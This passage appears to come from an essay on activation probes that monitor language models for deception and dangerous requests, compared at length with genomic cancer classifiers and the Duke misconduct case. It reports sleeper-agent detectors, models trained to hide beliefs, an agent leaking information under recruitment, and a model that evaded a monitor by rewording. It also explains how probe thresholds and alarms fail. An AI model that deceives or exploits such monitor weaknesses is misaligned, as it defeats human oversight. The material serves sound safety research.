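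AUROC hides the problem because it doesn't depend on how rare the dangerous cases are. It also averages over all thresholds, so very different probes can have the same AUROC. A probe that scores 1% of harmless cases above every dangerous case and the other 99% below has an AUROC of 0.99, but any threshold that catches a dangerous case also flags at least 1% of the harmless ones. A second probe that scores 99% of dangerous cases above every harmless case and the other 1% below also has an AUROC of 0.99, but it can catch 99% of dangerous cases with no false alarms.

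The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* was a milder case of the first kind. A probe can also become a better alarm while its AUROC falls. Gao trained a refusal-predicting probe specifically to perform well at low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at the 10% setting rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory because Gao had already seen the test results. A version aimed at the 5% setting lowered recall from 71.9% to 57.4%.

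False alarms add up over the steps of a long task just as they do over a long prompt. If each harmless step has an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, ten steps have a 40% chance of raising at least one. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports this problem with a probe meant to detect when an agent gives in to recruitment and leaks information. When the threshold was set to flag about 5% of calls in control episodes, the probe still raised an alarm in a sizeable share of the episodes in which the agent refused. With a stricter threshold that flagged about 5% of whole control episodes, it caught only about a third of leaking episodes before the first leak.

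### Checking the alarms

A second, more expensive check can make a low-precision alarm usable. Suppose a stronger model reviews the roughly 100,000 alarms from the ten million interactions, confirming 90% of the real ones and wrongly confirming 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 86 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about one in 13 confirmed alarms is real. Overall recall falls from 95% to 85.5%, because the second model rejects 10% of the real alarms and doesn't review the cases the probe missed.

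The result depends heavily on the assumption that the reviewer wrongly confirms only 1% of the probe's false alarms. These are harmless cases that look dangerous, so the reviewer will probably make more mistakes on them than on ordinary traffic. If it wrongly confirms 10% of them, only about one in 120 of the remaining alarms is real. Developers therefore need to measure the reviewer's false positive rate on cases the probe has flagged.

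Kramár and colleagues use a different arrangement for cyberattack requests. The probe decides alone when its score is very high or very low, and a language model decides the cases in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewing 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. The language model can catch some attacks the probe would have missed, but it doesn't review the probe's most confident false alarms.

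Doctors have long used two-stage screening for the same reason. About one postmenopausal woman in 2,500 develops ovarian cancer each year, according to *Autoantibodies, antigen-autoantibody complexes and antigens complement CA125*, and a positive screening result can lead to surgery. The paper's target is a precision of about 20%, using a blood test with a 2% false positive rate followed by an ultrasound scan that removes 90% of the false positives. Among 50,000 women, 20 would have cancer and about 1,000 others would have a positive blood test. The scan would reduce those 1,000 false positives to 100. Even if both stages caught every cancer, about 17% of operations would find one, slightly below the target.

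Even without its batch effects, the serum test of Petricoin and colleagues would have given mostly false positives in a population where cancer is rare. In its test samples, 43% of which came from women with cancer, 94% of positive results were correct. If one woman in 2,500 had cancer, only about one in 115 positive results would be correct at the same error rates.

Another way to raise precision is to test where the condition is more common. *Circulating Tumor DNA in Ovarian Cancer* notes that a blood test can be useful for women who already have a suspicious mass but produce too many false positives in healthy women. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests checking only high-value decisions, such as large money transfers, where attacks are more common. For a model that might sabotage its developer, this could mean monitoring changes to security code more closely than routine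 conversations. The developer would have to accept less protection against sabotage elsewhere.

The share of a test's alarms that are correct depends heavily on how rare its target is. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports trial results for Galleri, a blood test for many cancers at once. In the first of three yearly rounds, Galleri had a false positive rate of 0.44% and caught 37.2% of the cancers diagnosed within a year. Its recall was therefore 85 times its false positive rate, which is close to the imaginary probe's 95 times. Yet 58.0% of Galleri's positive results were correct, compared with about 0.1% of the probe's alarms, because cancer was far more common among the participants, at one in 62, than the probe's target is among its cases.

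By the third round, precision had fallen to 45.8%, mainly because Galleri now detected only 26.7% of cancers. Cancer was almost as common as before, and the false positive rate had risen slightly, to 0.50%. The first round had probably removed many of the cancers that were easiest to detect. A probe's recall could fall in the same way if developers keep fixing only the misbehaviour it detects.

Even with 1,127 cancers in the first round, the 95% interval for Galleri's recall ran from 34.4% to 40.0%. Of the people with a negative result, 98.98% had no cancer diagnosed within the year, only slightly more than the 98.4% of all participants who had none. Similarly, if only one interaction in 100,000 is dangerous, a probe that never flags an interaction is right 99.999% of the time.

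## Where activations differ from tissue samples

Activations are easier to work with than tissue in several ways, so probes may do better than the record of genomic classifiers suggests. For example, researchers in the Galleri trial had to test about 70,000 people to include 1,127 with cancer, while a probe builder can have a language model write that many lies in an afternoon. But pathologists can establish what a tumour is without looking at its gene expression, and there is no agreed way to establish that a model is deceiving someone.

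### Cheap examples and repeatable measurements

To compare lie detectors in *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) took trivia questions that a model answers correctly when nothing pushes it to lie. They asked each question twice, once after a prompt encouraging honesty and once after a prompt encouraging a lie. This gave about 5,000 test answers, and they could repeat the procedure on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Cancer researchers can sometimes compare tumour and healthy tissue from one patient, but they can't rerun the patient's illness with a different outcome. However, only 64 prompts supply the reasons for lying in the lie-detection study, so for a claim about new reasons to lie, the effective sample size is closer to 64 than to 5,000.

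Activations are also easy to measure again. A laboratory that processes the same tissue twice gets somewhat different expression values, and the tissue eventually runs out. Running a model twice on the same text gives almost the same activations. They can differ slightly because the computer rounds as it adds, so the total can change with the order of addition, which depends on how many texts it processes together (the batch size).

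In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using the same examples but changing the batch size or numerical precision between runs. The table shows the share of classifications that changed.

| Token whose activation the probe uses | All examples | Both runs generated the same tokens | The runs generated different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
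| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Rounding occasionally makes a model choose a different next token, after which the two runs produce different texts. This causes nearly all the changed verdicts. At 32-bit precision with only the batch size varied, the texts never diverged and none of 201,960 verdicts changed. A developer who wants repeatable verdicts at lower precision can store the generated text and run the model on it again before applying the probe.

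Khatri's probes detected spam and the sentiment of film reviews, tasks where few examples lie close to the threshold. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to measurement noise, because they must work at low false positive rates on harder cases. Even so, this noise looks like a minor problem for probes. Repeatable measurements can still be confounded, since a benchmark question has the same lettered answer options every time a model reads it.

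### Changing an activation to test its role

A gene whose expression goes with relapse may cause the relapse or merely accompany it, and nobody can go back and change the gene in the patients who supplied the data. Researchers can change an activation while a model is running and observe what the model does next. In steering, they add or subtract a multiple of a direction. In ablation, they remove the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

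x′ = x − (w·x)w

where x is the activation and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) includes a steering test with random directions as a control. Subtracting a direction derived from instructed lies lowered a judge's average fabrication score from 6.2 to 1.3, while subtracting random directions gave scores between 4.1 and 10.5. But subtracting one of the directions derived from spontaneous lies, at the same strength, raised the score to 20.4.

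A direction that detects a behaviour well can also be useless for controlling it. *Rift* reports a direction that separates lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.93. Adding it did not make a small model lie coherently, and subtracting it did not restore the truth in any of eight attempts. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims about misaligned models, notes that the best direction for predicting a behaviour may differ from the best one for steering it. A failed intervention therefore weakens the claim that a direction causes the behaviour, but does not show that it fails as a detector.

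In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the 100 features the probe weights most heavily and the 100 to which the model's answer is most sensitive. Only 12 features were on both lists. Removing shared features changed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for features only on the probe's list and 1% for random ones. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap narrowed, with 12.2% of answers changing for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features. The probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence about which features drive the answer.

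A more basic problem with using ablation to test whether a model needs some piece of information is that ablation may not remove the information. In the toy model with four equally good probes, deleting one probe's direction left the information available to the other three. If later layers of a real model use the deleted direction, the model fails even though the information is still there, and if they use another direction, it keeps working even though it needs the information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) ablated a probe's direction and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was as accurate as the original in almost every case.

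Jiang's replacement test deletes one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe beats chance. It then compares the damage to the model with the damage from deleting equally many random directions. On two artificial tasks, deleting a single direction had reduced small networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten cases, while random deletions reduced it by at most 3.9%. This reversed the conclusion that the networks didn't use the information, since they could hardly work without it. But the method removes only what a linear probe can detect, and in larger networks of 130 and 160 million parameters it often reached its limit of 256 directions before probes fell to chance. Applying it to deception in a large model would be much harder.

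### When two examples are enough

Models may represent some concepts so strongly that a probe needs hardly any data. With two training examples and 4,096 equally noisy directions, the accuracy formula for the difference-of-means probe gives about 54% if the signal has length 2 and 98% if it has length 10. Anthropic's sleeper-agent detector of April 2024, built from two texts, is the best-known example.

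The signal in the sleeper agents was unusually strong. The best of 1,000 random directions separated dangerous from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.953. In the toy model with a signal of length 10, the best of 1,000 would reach only about 0.76, so the real signal must have been stronger than the toy model's, or there must have been far fewer noisy directions. In some middle layers, whether a coding question would trigger bad code was the largest source of variation among the activations.

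As a control, Anthropic applied the same method to Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training and found nothing, so the detector was not simply responding to the year in the prompt. But in a second control, contrast pairs built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. The direction is therefore easy to find from many starting points, and a near-perfect score is poor evidence that a probe built from the question "Are you a helpful AI?" detects anything specific to hidden goals.

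### Learning from a handful of positives

Developers who catch a model misbehaving may have only a few examples of it but a huge number of examples of ordinary behaviour. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether the ordinary examples can make up for the shortage. They trained probes to detect spam in emails and dishonest answers in MASK, pairing a few positives with either an equal number of negatives or many more (1,750 for spam, 340 for MASK).

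| Gain from adding negatives | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |

Recall is measured at a 1% false positive rate. All the figures are averages over the five probe designs with the highest AUROC, so they describe the better designs.

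The toy model explains why the gain is modest. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the noise in each direction of w has variance (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)/4. This is 0.1 for five of each and about 0.05 for five positives and 1,750 negatives. With equal classes to start, even unlimited negatives can only halve this variance, which doubling both classes would also do.

Doubling the number of positives with synthetic spam from GPT-4o mini raised AUROC by 0.026, roughly as much as doubling it with real spam. Generating ten or twenty times as many lowered performance, apparently because the probes began to learn the generator's style.

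Tyagi and Heimersheim qualify the claim in their title, noting that spam is an easy concept for a language model, that they probed only one layer per model, and that some of the synthetic emails were near-copies of each other. On text messages instead of emails, extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031. Their method is worth using when positives are scarce, but it assumes that someone has correctly identified those few positives.

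### No reference test for deception

Pathologists diagnose tissue samples without using the gene measurements, and a second pathologist can check the first. The diagnosis can still be wrong, as it may have been for some of the disputed colon samples. A patient's relapse is even easier to establish than a diagnosis. Smith and colleagues argue that strategic deception, in which an agent causes a false belief in order to achieve something, has no such reference test.

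Deceptive behaviour can be a conditioned response. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without any understanding of what they believe. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have worked out how to mislead its owner, or may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. An experimenter could test this by having the owner act sceptical and seeing whether the dog changes tactics. The same ambiguity arises with a model rewarded in training for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which could be a plan to fool the monitor or just a habit of harsher wording.

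A model may also give a false answer because it is playing a role. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would send such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. It rarely guessed this for system prompts from real applications. The "dishonest" answers in Tyagi and Heimersheim's data also come from MASK, so some of their positives may not be attempts to deceive anyone.

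Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt really changed Gemini's belief about itself, a detector that did not flag its answers was correct.

A problem of inference underlies all three. Biologists can work out what an animal believes from what it does because they can reasonably assume that it wants food or safety. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, and in a chat the only behaviour to observe is the text it produces.

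### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem and think each is useful but insufficient.

Researchers can target known falsehoods instead of intent, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did. They still have to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says, and decide whether a character's lines in a story count as false. They can also take labels from the model's written reasoning, where a plan to deceive is usually obvious. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its plan, so a detector that only detects talk of deceiving would score perfectly against these labels. More capable models may learn not to write such plans down.

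Training shapes what a model does and does not necessarily give it the intended belief. This is a problem for the seemingly more direct approach of training a model to hold a known belief and lie about it. The more thoroughly researchers train the model to hide the belief, the fewer ways they have to check that it has the belief.

Another option is to study agents in realistic settings, where their actions can contradict their words. But any one action then has more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all. *The Point of No Return* (2026) moves towards this with five simulated settings, such as selling a car, where deception benefits the agent but no prompt asks for it. Because the full facts are known, a program can label deceptive actions, but the labels don't record the reasons for them. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents,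 has its judge assess deceptive behaviour and strategic deception separately, and allows the answer "insufficient evidence" for strategic deception. This prevents overclaiming but leaves those cases unresolved.

The last workaround is to hope that detectors trained on simple deception will also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues object that, without confirmed examples of strategic deception, nobody can check whether this works, though they do not predict that it will fail.

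Cooney and colleagues have since taken the training approach furthest. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then trained 13 new models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One believes the user is a woman and uses feminine word forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but when asked, it says it has no information about the user's gender.

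Two activation probes and a detector based on the model's word probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies induced by a prompt. They scored 0.50 to 0.65 on the 13 trained models. A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that proving a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so they can build test cases only from lies that some method already detects.

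Given these arguments, Anthropic's AUROC of 0.993 can't be read as an estimate of recall on strategic deception without evidence that the model's behaviour is strategic. The labels only mark which prompts make the model write insecure code, and that behaviour may be a conditioned reflex. A test for strategy would vary what the model has reason to believe, for instance by telling it that an expert will review the code, and check whether its behaviour adapts.

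A probe can also learn the wrong variable if its training labels are ambiguous. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models in a game to tell a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are identical, so a probe trained only on those cases could be learning either. In one model, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit when tested on rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same activations. Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that the model had hidden the truth, although the activations still contained it. The game is very simple and states the bit in the prompt, so the second probe may only have found a copy of the input.

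### Each new model needs a new validation

A gene signature can stay in use for years because next year's patients have the same genes. A new language model has its own internal directions, so developers have to train a new probe for it. Updates to an existing model can also make a probe obsolete. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, updated the models and tested the old probes again. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. Probes for private information were affected most and probes for refusals least. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that quantisation did little harm, while fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests lowered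 its probes' AUROC by roughly 8 to 10 points on a 100-point scale.

The information usually remains in the activations after the update. In Duan's checks, retraining the probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the signal had mostly moved to a different direction.

A probe's false positive rate can change sharply while its AUROC barely moves. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then tested 18 combinations of model update and dataset. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18. If harmless scores follow a normal curve, raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations is enough to produce such a rise, and it leaves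 AUROC unchanged because the scores keep the same ranking. Such a shift is much like the batch effect from a new chip.

After a model update, developers can easily restore a probe's false positive rate by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold. This requires no new labels, but they need labelled dangerous examples to check recall. A threshold can also be wrong from the start. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the released code that set the threshold for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe. After correction, the probe's recall at a 1% false positive rate was 73.2%, well below the published 95% to 99%.

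A retrained probe needs a demanding test. Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one retrained for a new system prompt and one carried over from another prompt. Both were perfect on held-out cases with an ally, but on cases with a rival the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the carried-over probe scored 0.986. The test examples may need replacing as well. Smith and colleagues describe a prompt that pressures models to answer a question about viruses wrongly, supposedly to stop a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer but told the user it was deliberate, so the user was not deceived. Training can also change what can be read from a model's activations, even when nobody trains the model to evade a probe.

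### Which safety claims this affects

| Difference from tissue samples | "The probe separates examples like its training data" | "The probe works in deployment" | "No alarm means no danger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap examples | helps | helps if they are varied | helps little |
| Repeatable measurements | helps | helps | helps little |
| Interventions | no effect | helps little | could help |
| Very strong signals | helps | helps if real cases share them | helps little |
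| No reference test for deception | makes the label ambiguous | hurts | hurts most |
| Frequent model changes | hurts until retraining | hurts | hurts |

Interventions matter most for the claim that a model is behaving safely if the probe raises no alarm. To rely on that claim, a developer needs reason to think that the model could not misbehave without whatever the probe detects. Jiang's test of deleting a whole set of directions can check this, but only for kinds of misbehaviour that researchers can already produce and label.

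The missing reference test matters much less for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, because such requests are easier to label. Examples for these probes are cheap to produce and measurements are repeatable, but the probes must be revalidated after each update, which is the main extra work. For deception, Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors may still be useful as one auditing tool among several. They think current methods are far from supporting high-confidence claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that it has no hidden goal.

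## Retractions, locked classifiers and open data

Outsiders can find a biased cross-validation or a batch effect only if they can redo the analysis. In 2006 researchers at Duke University began publishing tests for choosing cancer drugs, and their work contained reversed labels, shifted gene lists and falsified data. Two outside statisticians spent about three years working out part of what had gone wrong, while doctors were using the tests to choose patients' treatment. The case led to stricter rules for locking, testing and publishing classifiers, and most of them have a close equivalent for probes.

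### Choosing drugs from cell lines

In late 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke described a way to predict which chemotherapy would work for a patient. As Baggerly and Coombes (2009) explain in *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines*, the method starts from the NCI60, a panel of 60 laboratory-grown cancer cell lines with public records of how each line reacts to the drugs in use. For each drug, the Duke group picked the most sensitive and most resistant lines and found the genes whose expression differed most between them. They then fitted a formula to those genes and applied it to patients' tumours. They reported success with seven drugs, and by August 2009 more than 200 papers had cited the work.

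Duke started three clinical trials that used such tests to choose patients' drugs. The Institute of Medicine gives these figures in its account of the case:

| Trial | Tests used, by drug | Began | Patients planned | Enrolled by July 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early breast cancer | doxorubicin, docetaxel | April 2008 | 270 | 56 |
| Advanced lung cancer | cisplatin | 2007 | 80 | 47 |
| Early lung cancer | pemetrexed, vinorelbine | October 2007 | 117 | 24 |

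Even taken at face value, the evidence for some of these tests was weak. The group had tried the cisplatin test on ovarian cancer but did not report trying it on lung tumours before using it in a lung cancer trial. The vinorelbine test seems never to have been published. In March 2008 Potti told the National Cancer Institute (NCI) that it was "probably a little bit premature" to sort patients with the pemetrexed test, although a trial that did so had already been open for five months.

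Duke suspended the trials in October 2009 and restarted them in February 2010 after an outside review. It suspended them again in July 2010 and ended them between November 2010 and February 2011.

### Errors that outsiders could reconstruct

Researchers at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the method and asked the statisticians Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes to examine it. Duke's posted table for doxorubicin had no names on its rows or sample columns. To identify its contents, the statisticians compared every row with the public NCI60 measurements until all 8,958 rows had a perfect match. For other drugs, they ran Duke's software on different sets of cell lines until it reproduced the published figure.

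| Test | What Baggerly and Coombes found |
|---|---|
| Doxorubicin | "Sensitive" and "resistant" were reversed in the training data. Only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant. |
| Cisplatin | The published gene list was off by one row. Four of its 45 entries did not come from the analysis, and the chip did not even measure two of them. |
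| Pemetrexed | The gene list was off by one row and the labels were reversed. |
| Drug combinations | Three different formulas were in use. For the best single drug, the published AUROC was 0.943 and the recalculated one 0.348. |
| Temozolomide | The published figure was the one for cisplatin. |

A gene list that is off by one row misleads readers, but the formula behind it may still be correct, and the Duke group called most of the errors clerical. Reversed labels are much more dangerous, because doctors who rely on a test that confuses resistance with sensitivity will choose the drug least likely to help. Baggerly and Coombes found that the labels were reversed between sources at least once for every drug they could check more than once, and they warned that the trials might be putting patients at risk.

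The four stray entries in the cisplatin list included ERCC1 and ERCC4, genes that help cells repair DNA. The paper had cited these two genes as a biological reason to believe the test, and readers found this plausible, but the analysis had never selected them. In *The Importance of Reproducibility in High-Throughput Biology*, a talk looking back on the case, Baggerly (2021) warns that intuition about what makes sense is very poor with so many variables. The same caution applies to trusting a probe because its most heavily weighted sparse-autoencoder features have suitable names.

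One of the combination formulas was wrong on its face. For a mixture of four drugs, the group computed the chance of a response as

t + f + a + c − t·f·a·c

where each letter is the predicted chance that one of the drugs works. If each chance is 0.5, the formula gives 1.94, which cannot be a probability. (The right answer for four independent drugs is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 0.94.) Every patient's result came out above 1, so the group set the largest to 1, the smallest to 0 and spread the rest between them. A patient's score therefore depended on who else was in the dataset, which makes no sense for a test that has to advise one patient at a time.

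When Baggerly and Coombes followed the procedure without these errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

All of these mistakes are easy to make with probes. In the widely used Transformers library, the list of activations begins with the token embeddings, so entry 12 holds the output of the twelfth layer, which is layer 11 when counting from zero. Some deception probes have an AUROC far below 0.5 on new datasets, and reversed labels could produce a similar result. Nothing suggests that a coding error caused those scores, but it's worth ruling one out before concluding that a model represents two kinds of lie in opposite ways.

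### Falsified data that looked consistent

Readers could not catch the errors from the published methods. According to the Institute of Medicine, the first paper cited a description of a different statistical method from the one used and reported using a test for survival times where it did not apply. The data and code on a Duke website were not enough to reproduce the results. The group issued two corrections, but after the second, its new list of 95 test samples still contained 15 duplicates, six of them with contradictory labels. Two journals declined to publish letters from the statisticians.

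Full release of data and code would have exposed these errors much sooner, but not the false outcomes in some of the validation data. In one dataset of 133 breast cancer patients from MD Anderson, 34 had responded to treatment and 99 had not. Duke's copy had the same totals but the wrong outcome for 24 patients, 12 in each direction. The doxorubicin test appeared to work only with the wrong outcomes, so anyone who ran correct code on Duke's file would have reproduced the false result. Because the totals matched, only a comparison with the hospital's own records could have revealed the errors.

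The Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) announced that Potti had engaged in research misconduct, including reversing the status of those 24 patients and altering cisplatin data that went to the NCI. Grens's *Oncologist Found Guilty of Misconduct* reports that the findings concern six grant applications and nine papers that journals have since retracted. According to The Cancer Letter's *ORI's Deal with Potti Doesn't Address The Role Duke Deans Played* (2015), Potti admitted no wrongdoing and accepted a five-year ban from research funded by the US Public Health Service. The settlement did not address Duke's own responsibility.

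The shifted gene lists need no such explanation. Baggerly and Coombes had found similar errors in other groups' work, including a dataset in which someone had deleted a single spreadsheet cell, which mislabelled about a third of the data. Intent is hard to infer from an error alone, but errors that make a result look better tend to survive longer because people are less likely to look for them.

*Findings of the Office of Research Misconduct* (2015), a blog post on the case, quotes a whistleblower's complaint that "Only those samples which fit the model best in cross validation were included." Suppose a useless classifier is right about 30 of 60 samples. A team that keeps only those 30 can report perfect accuracy, and anyone who reruns its code on them will get the same result. A probe builder who discards transcripts as "ambiguous" after seeing their scores does the same thing, whatever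 the motive. Probe builders can protect against this by releasing the discarded examples too, with the reason for each exclusion and a link from every label to its original transcript.

Almost nobody close to the work reported problems with it. None of Potti's 162 co-authors on 40 papers had asked for a retraction before Duke contacted them. By August 2011, Duke expected about two-thirds of the papers to be partly or fully retracted.

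### Locking a probe

In its 2012 report, the Institute of Medicine's central demand was that classifiers be locked. The Duke tests were not locked. For example, the group had used different thresholds for breast and ovarian tumours, so the two validations could not have tested one fixed procedure. The Institute recommended that developers confirm the locked test on independent samples, and that the people applying it should not know the patients' outcomes until they have finished. Once a trial begins, changing the test requires an amended protocol, and a substantial change may mean starting the trial again.

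A locked classifier has to include its preprocessing. Simon's *Analysis of DNA microarray expression data* describes a normalisation method that replaces each measurement with the value at the same percentile on a chosen reference chip. Swapping the reference chip changes every patient's score, even if the genes and weights stay the same. Similarly, changing the system prompt can change a probe's scores even if the probe's weights stay the same.

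| Part of the lock | Gene-expression test | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Type of chip, list of genes | Exact model version and numerical precision, layer, token positions |
| Preprocessing | Normalisation and any reference sample | System prompt, text template, any averaging or rescaling of activations |
| Formula | Weight of each gene | w and b, or the full network |
| Decision | Cut-off | Threshold, and the rule for combining scores over a long text |
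| Intended use | Cancer type and drug | Kind of misbehaviour and kind of traffic |

This reform is the easiest to transfer. Saving a probe's settings takes almost no effort, and a developer can prove that it saved them before the test without revealing them at that point. The developer publishes a cryptographic hash of the file, which is a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. After the test, it shows the file to an evaluator, who can check it against the hash. But a developer could publish hashes for 20 different probes and reveal only the one that performed best. The rule must therefore require developers to register only one probe per claim or report on every probe they registered.

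Locking a probe only ensures that a later test applies to the version people will use, so that nobody can make a bad result disappear by quietly adjusting the probe. Locking doesn't show that the probe works, and it would have preserved the reversed labels in Duke's classifiers.

Model updates are the main difficulty, because fine-tuning often degrades an existing probe. By the Institute of Medicine's standard, an update changes the measurement, so developers must validate the probe again. They release models too often for slow validation, so they could also lock the procedure for building a probe: the training texts, the rule for choosing a layer and the rule for setting the threshold. After each update, they would repeat the procedure and test the new probe. These tests would show whether the procedure keeps producing good probes, although a failure on one model version would still matter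 for that version.

### Sealed tests with hidden controls

A locked classifier needs to be tested on data that its developer has not seen. The largest trial of this idea in genomics was the second phase of the MicroArray Quality Control project (MAQC-II), which the US Food and Drug Administration led and Shi and colleagues reported in 2010. Thirty-six teams used six datasets to build more than 30,000 models for 13 endpoints, such as whether a breast tumour would disappear under chemotherapy. The teams had to commit to their models before receiving the validation data.

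Four of the endpoints were controls, and the teams did not know which. Two were the patients' sex, which any sound analysis should predict almost perfectly. The other two were random labels, which no model can predict better than chance on new patients, so they mainly serve to test the teams' own estimates of accuracy. If a team's cross-validation gives high accuracy on random labels, its procedure is biased, and its estimates for the other endpoints deserve the same doubt.

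Performance depended mostly on how hard the endpoint was to predict and how skilled the team was, while quite different methods did about equally well. If the same holds for probes, the choice between logistic regression and difference of means will matter less than whether a given kind of deception can be detected in the activations and whether the team makes mistakes.

For probes, an outside holder could prepare a package of tasks with neutral names. One task might be to identify the prompt's language, an easy positive control that would expose swapped labels or a wrong layer. Another might have random labels. A third might be to distinguish harmless text from two sources, which would show how strongly a team's probes respond to source alone. The team would return a locked probe for each task with a forecast of its AUROC. With 200 sealed examples per class, a useless probe's AUROC falls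 between 0.44 and 0.56 about 95% of the time, so a score of 0.70 on random labels would mean someone had seen the answers.

Testing a probe on the real task requires known positives, which are easy to get for cyberattack requests and hard to get for deception. For deception, the holder would probably have to use copies of the model trained to hide a goal or a belief. But that training also shifts the activations, so a probe could fail on such a copy even if it is good at detecting deception, or flag the copy only because it was retrained. The package should therefore include other copies that were trained just as heavily, but not to hide anything. Even then, success would show only that the probe can detect deliberately trained deception.

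Sealed tests also become less reliable with repeated use. A useless probe with a 5% chance of passing one test has a 51% chance of passing at least one of 14 independent tests. Submitting 14 variants to the same test is somewhat less risky if the variants are similar, but a team that sees its scores can also tune its probe to the test's peculiarities. The test's holder can limit attempts, return only "pass" or "fail", and replace part of the material every time. If test transcripts leak, the next language model may be trained on them and learn to recognise them, a problem that does not arise with tumours.

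Sealed tests are worth using now, even if they are imperfect. Random labels and an easy control take little work to prepare, and they test a team's procedure even when nobody can supply trustworthy examples of deception.

### Checklists and whether researchers follow them

Reporting guidelines are less demanding than locking a classifier or running a sealed test. Lisa McShane, an NCI statistician who later uncovered many of the problems at Duke, led the development of the 2005 REMARK guidelines for tumour marker studies. Their 20 items include how many patients dropped out at each stage and why, which would expose the kind of sample selection that the Duke whistleblower described. TRIPOD+AI, published by Collins and colleagues in 2024, has 27 items for clinical prediction models, including those built with machine learning. Researchers who follow it report the full model, so that others can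 compute predictions for new patients, and state where to find the data and code.

There is little evidence that such guidelines change behaviour. Sekula and colleagues (2017) scored papers on ten of the REMARK items. The average was 53% in an earlier sample and 58% in later papers, and later papers that cited REMARK scored no better than those that didn't. Rules on data release have also had limited success. Baggerly and Coombes cite a survey of 18 papers in *Nature Genetics*, which required authors to deposit their raw data. Outsiders could not reproduce the results of ten of these papers, even in principle.

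Selective reporting persists in newer work. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, had a language model extract information from 3,575 papers that try to explain the predictions of genomic models. In 86% of them, researchers used a single explanation method, and most reported only one to three successful examples. In the group's own tests, the importance rankings from different methods correlated weakly, with an average below 0.4 for every pair. A probe paper that shows three hand-picked transcripts flagged by the probe offers the same kind of evidence.

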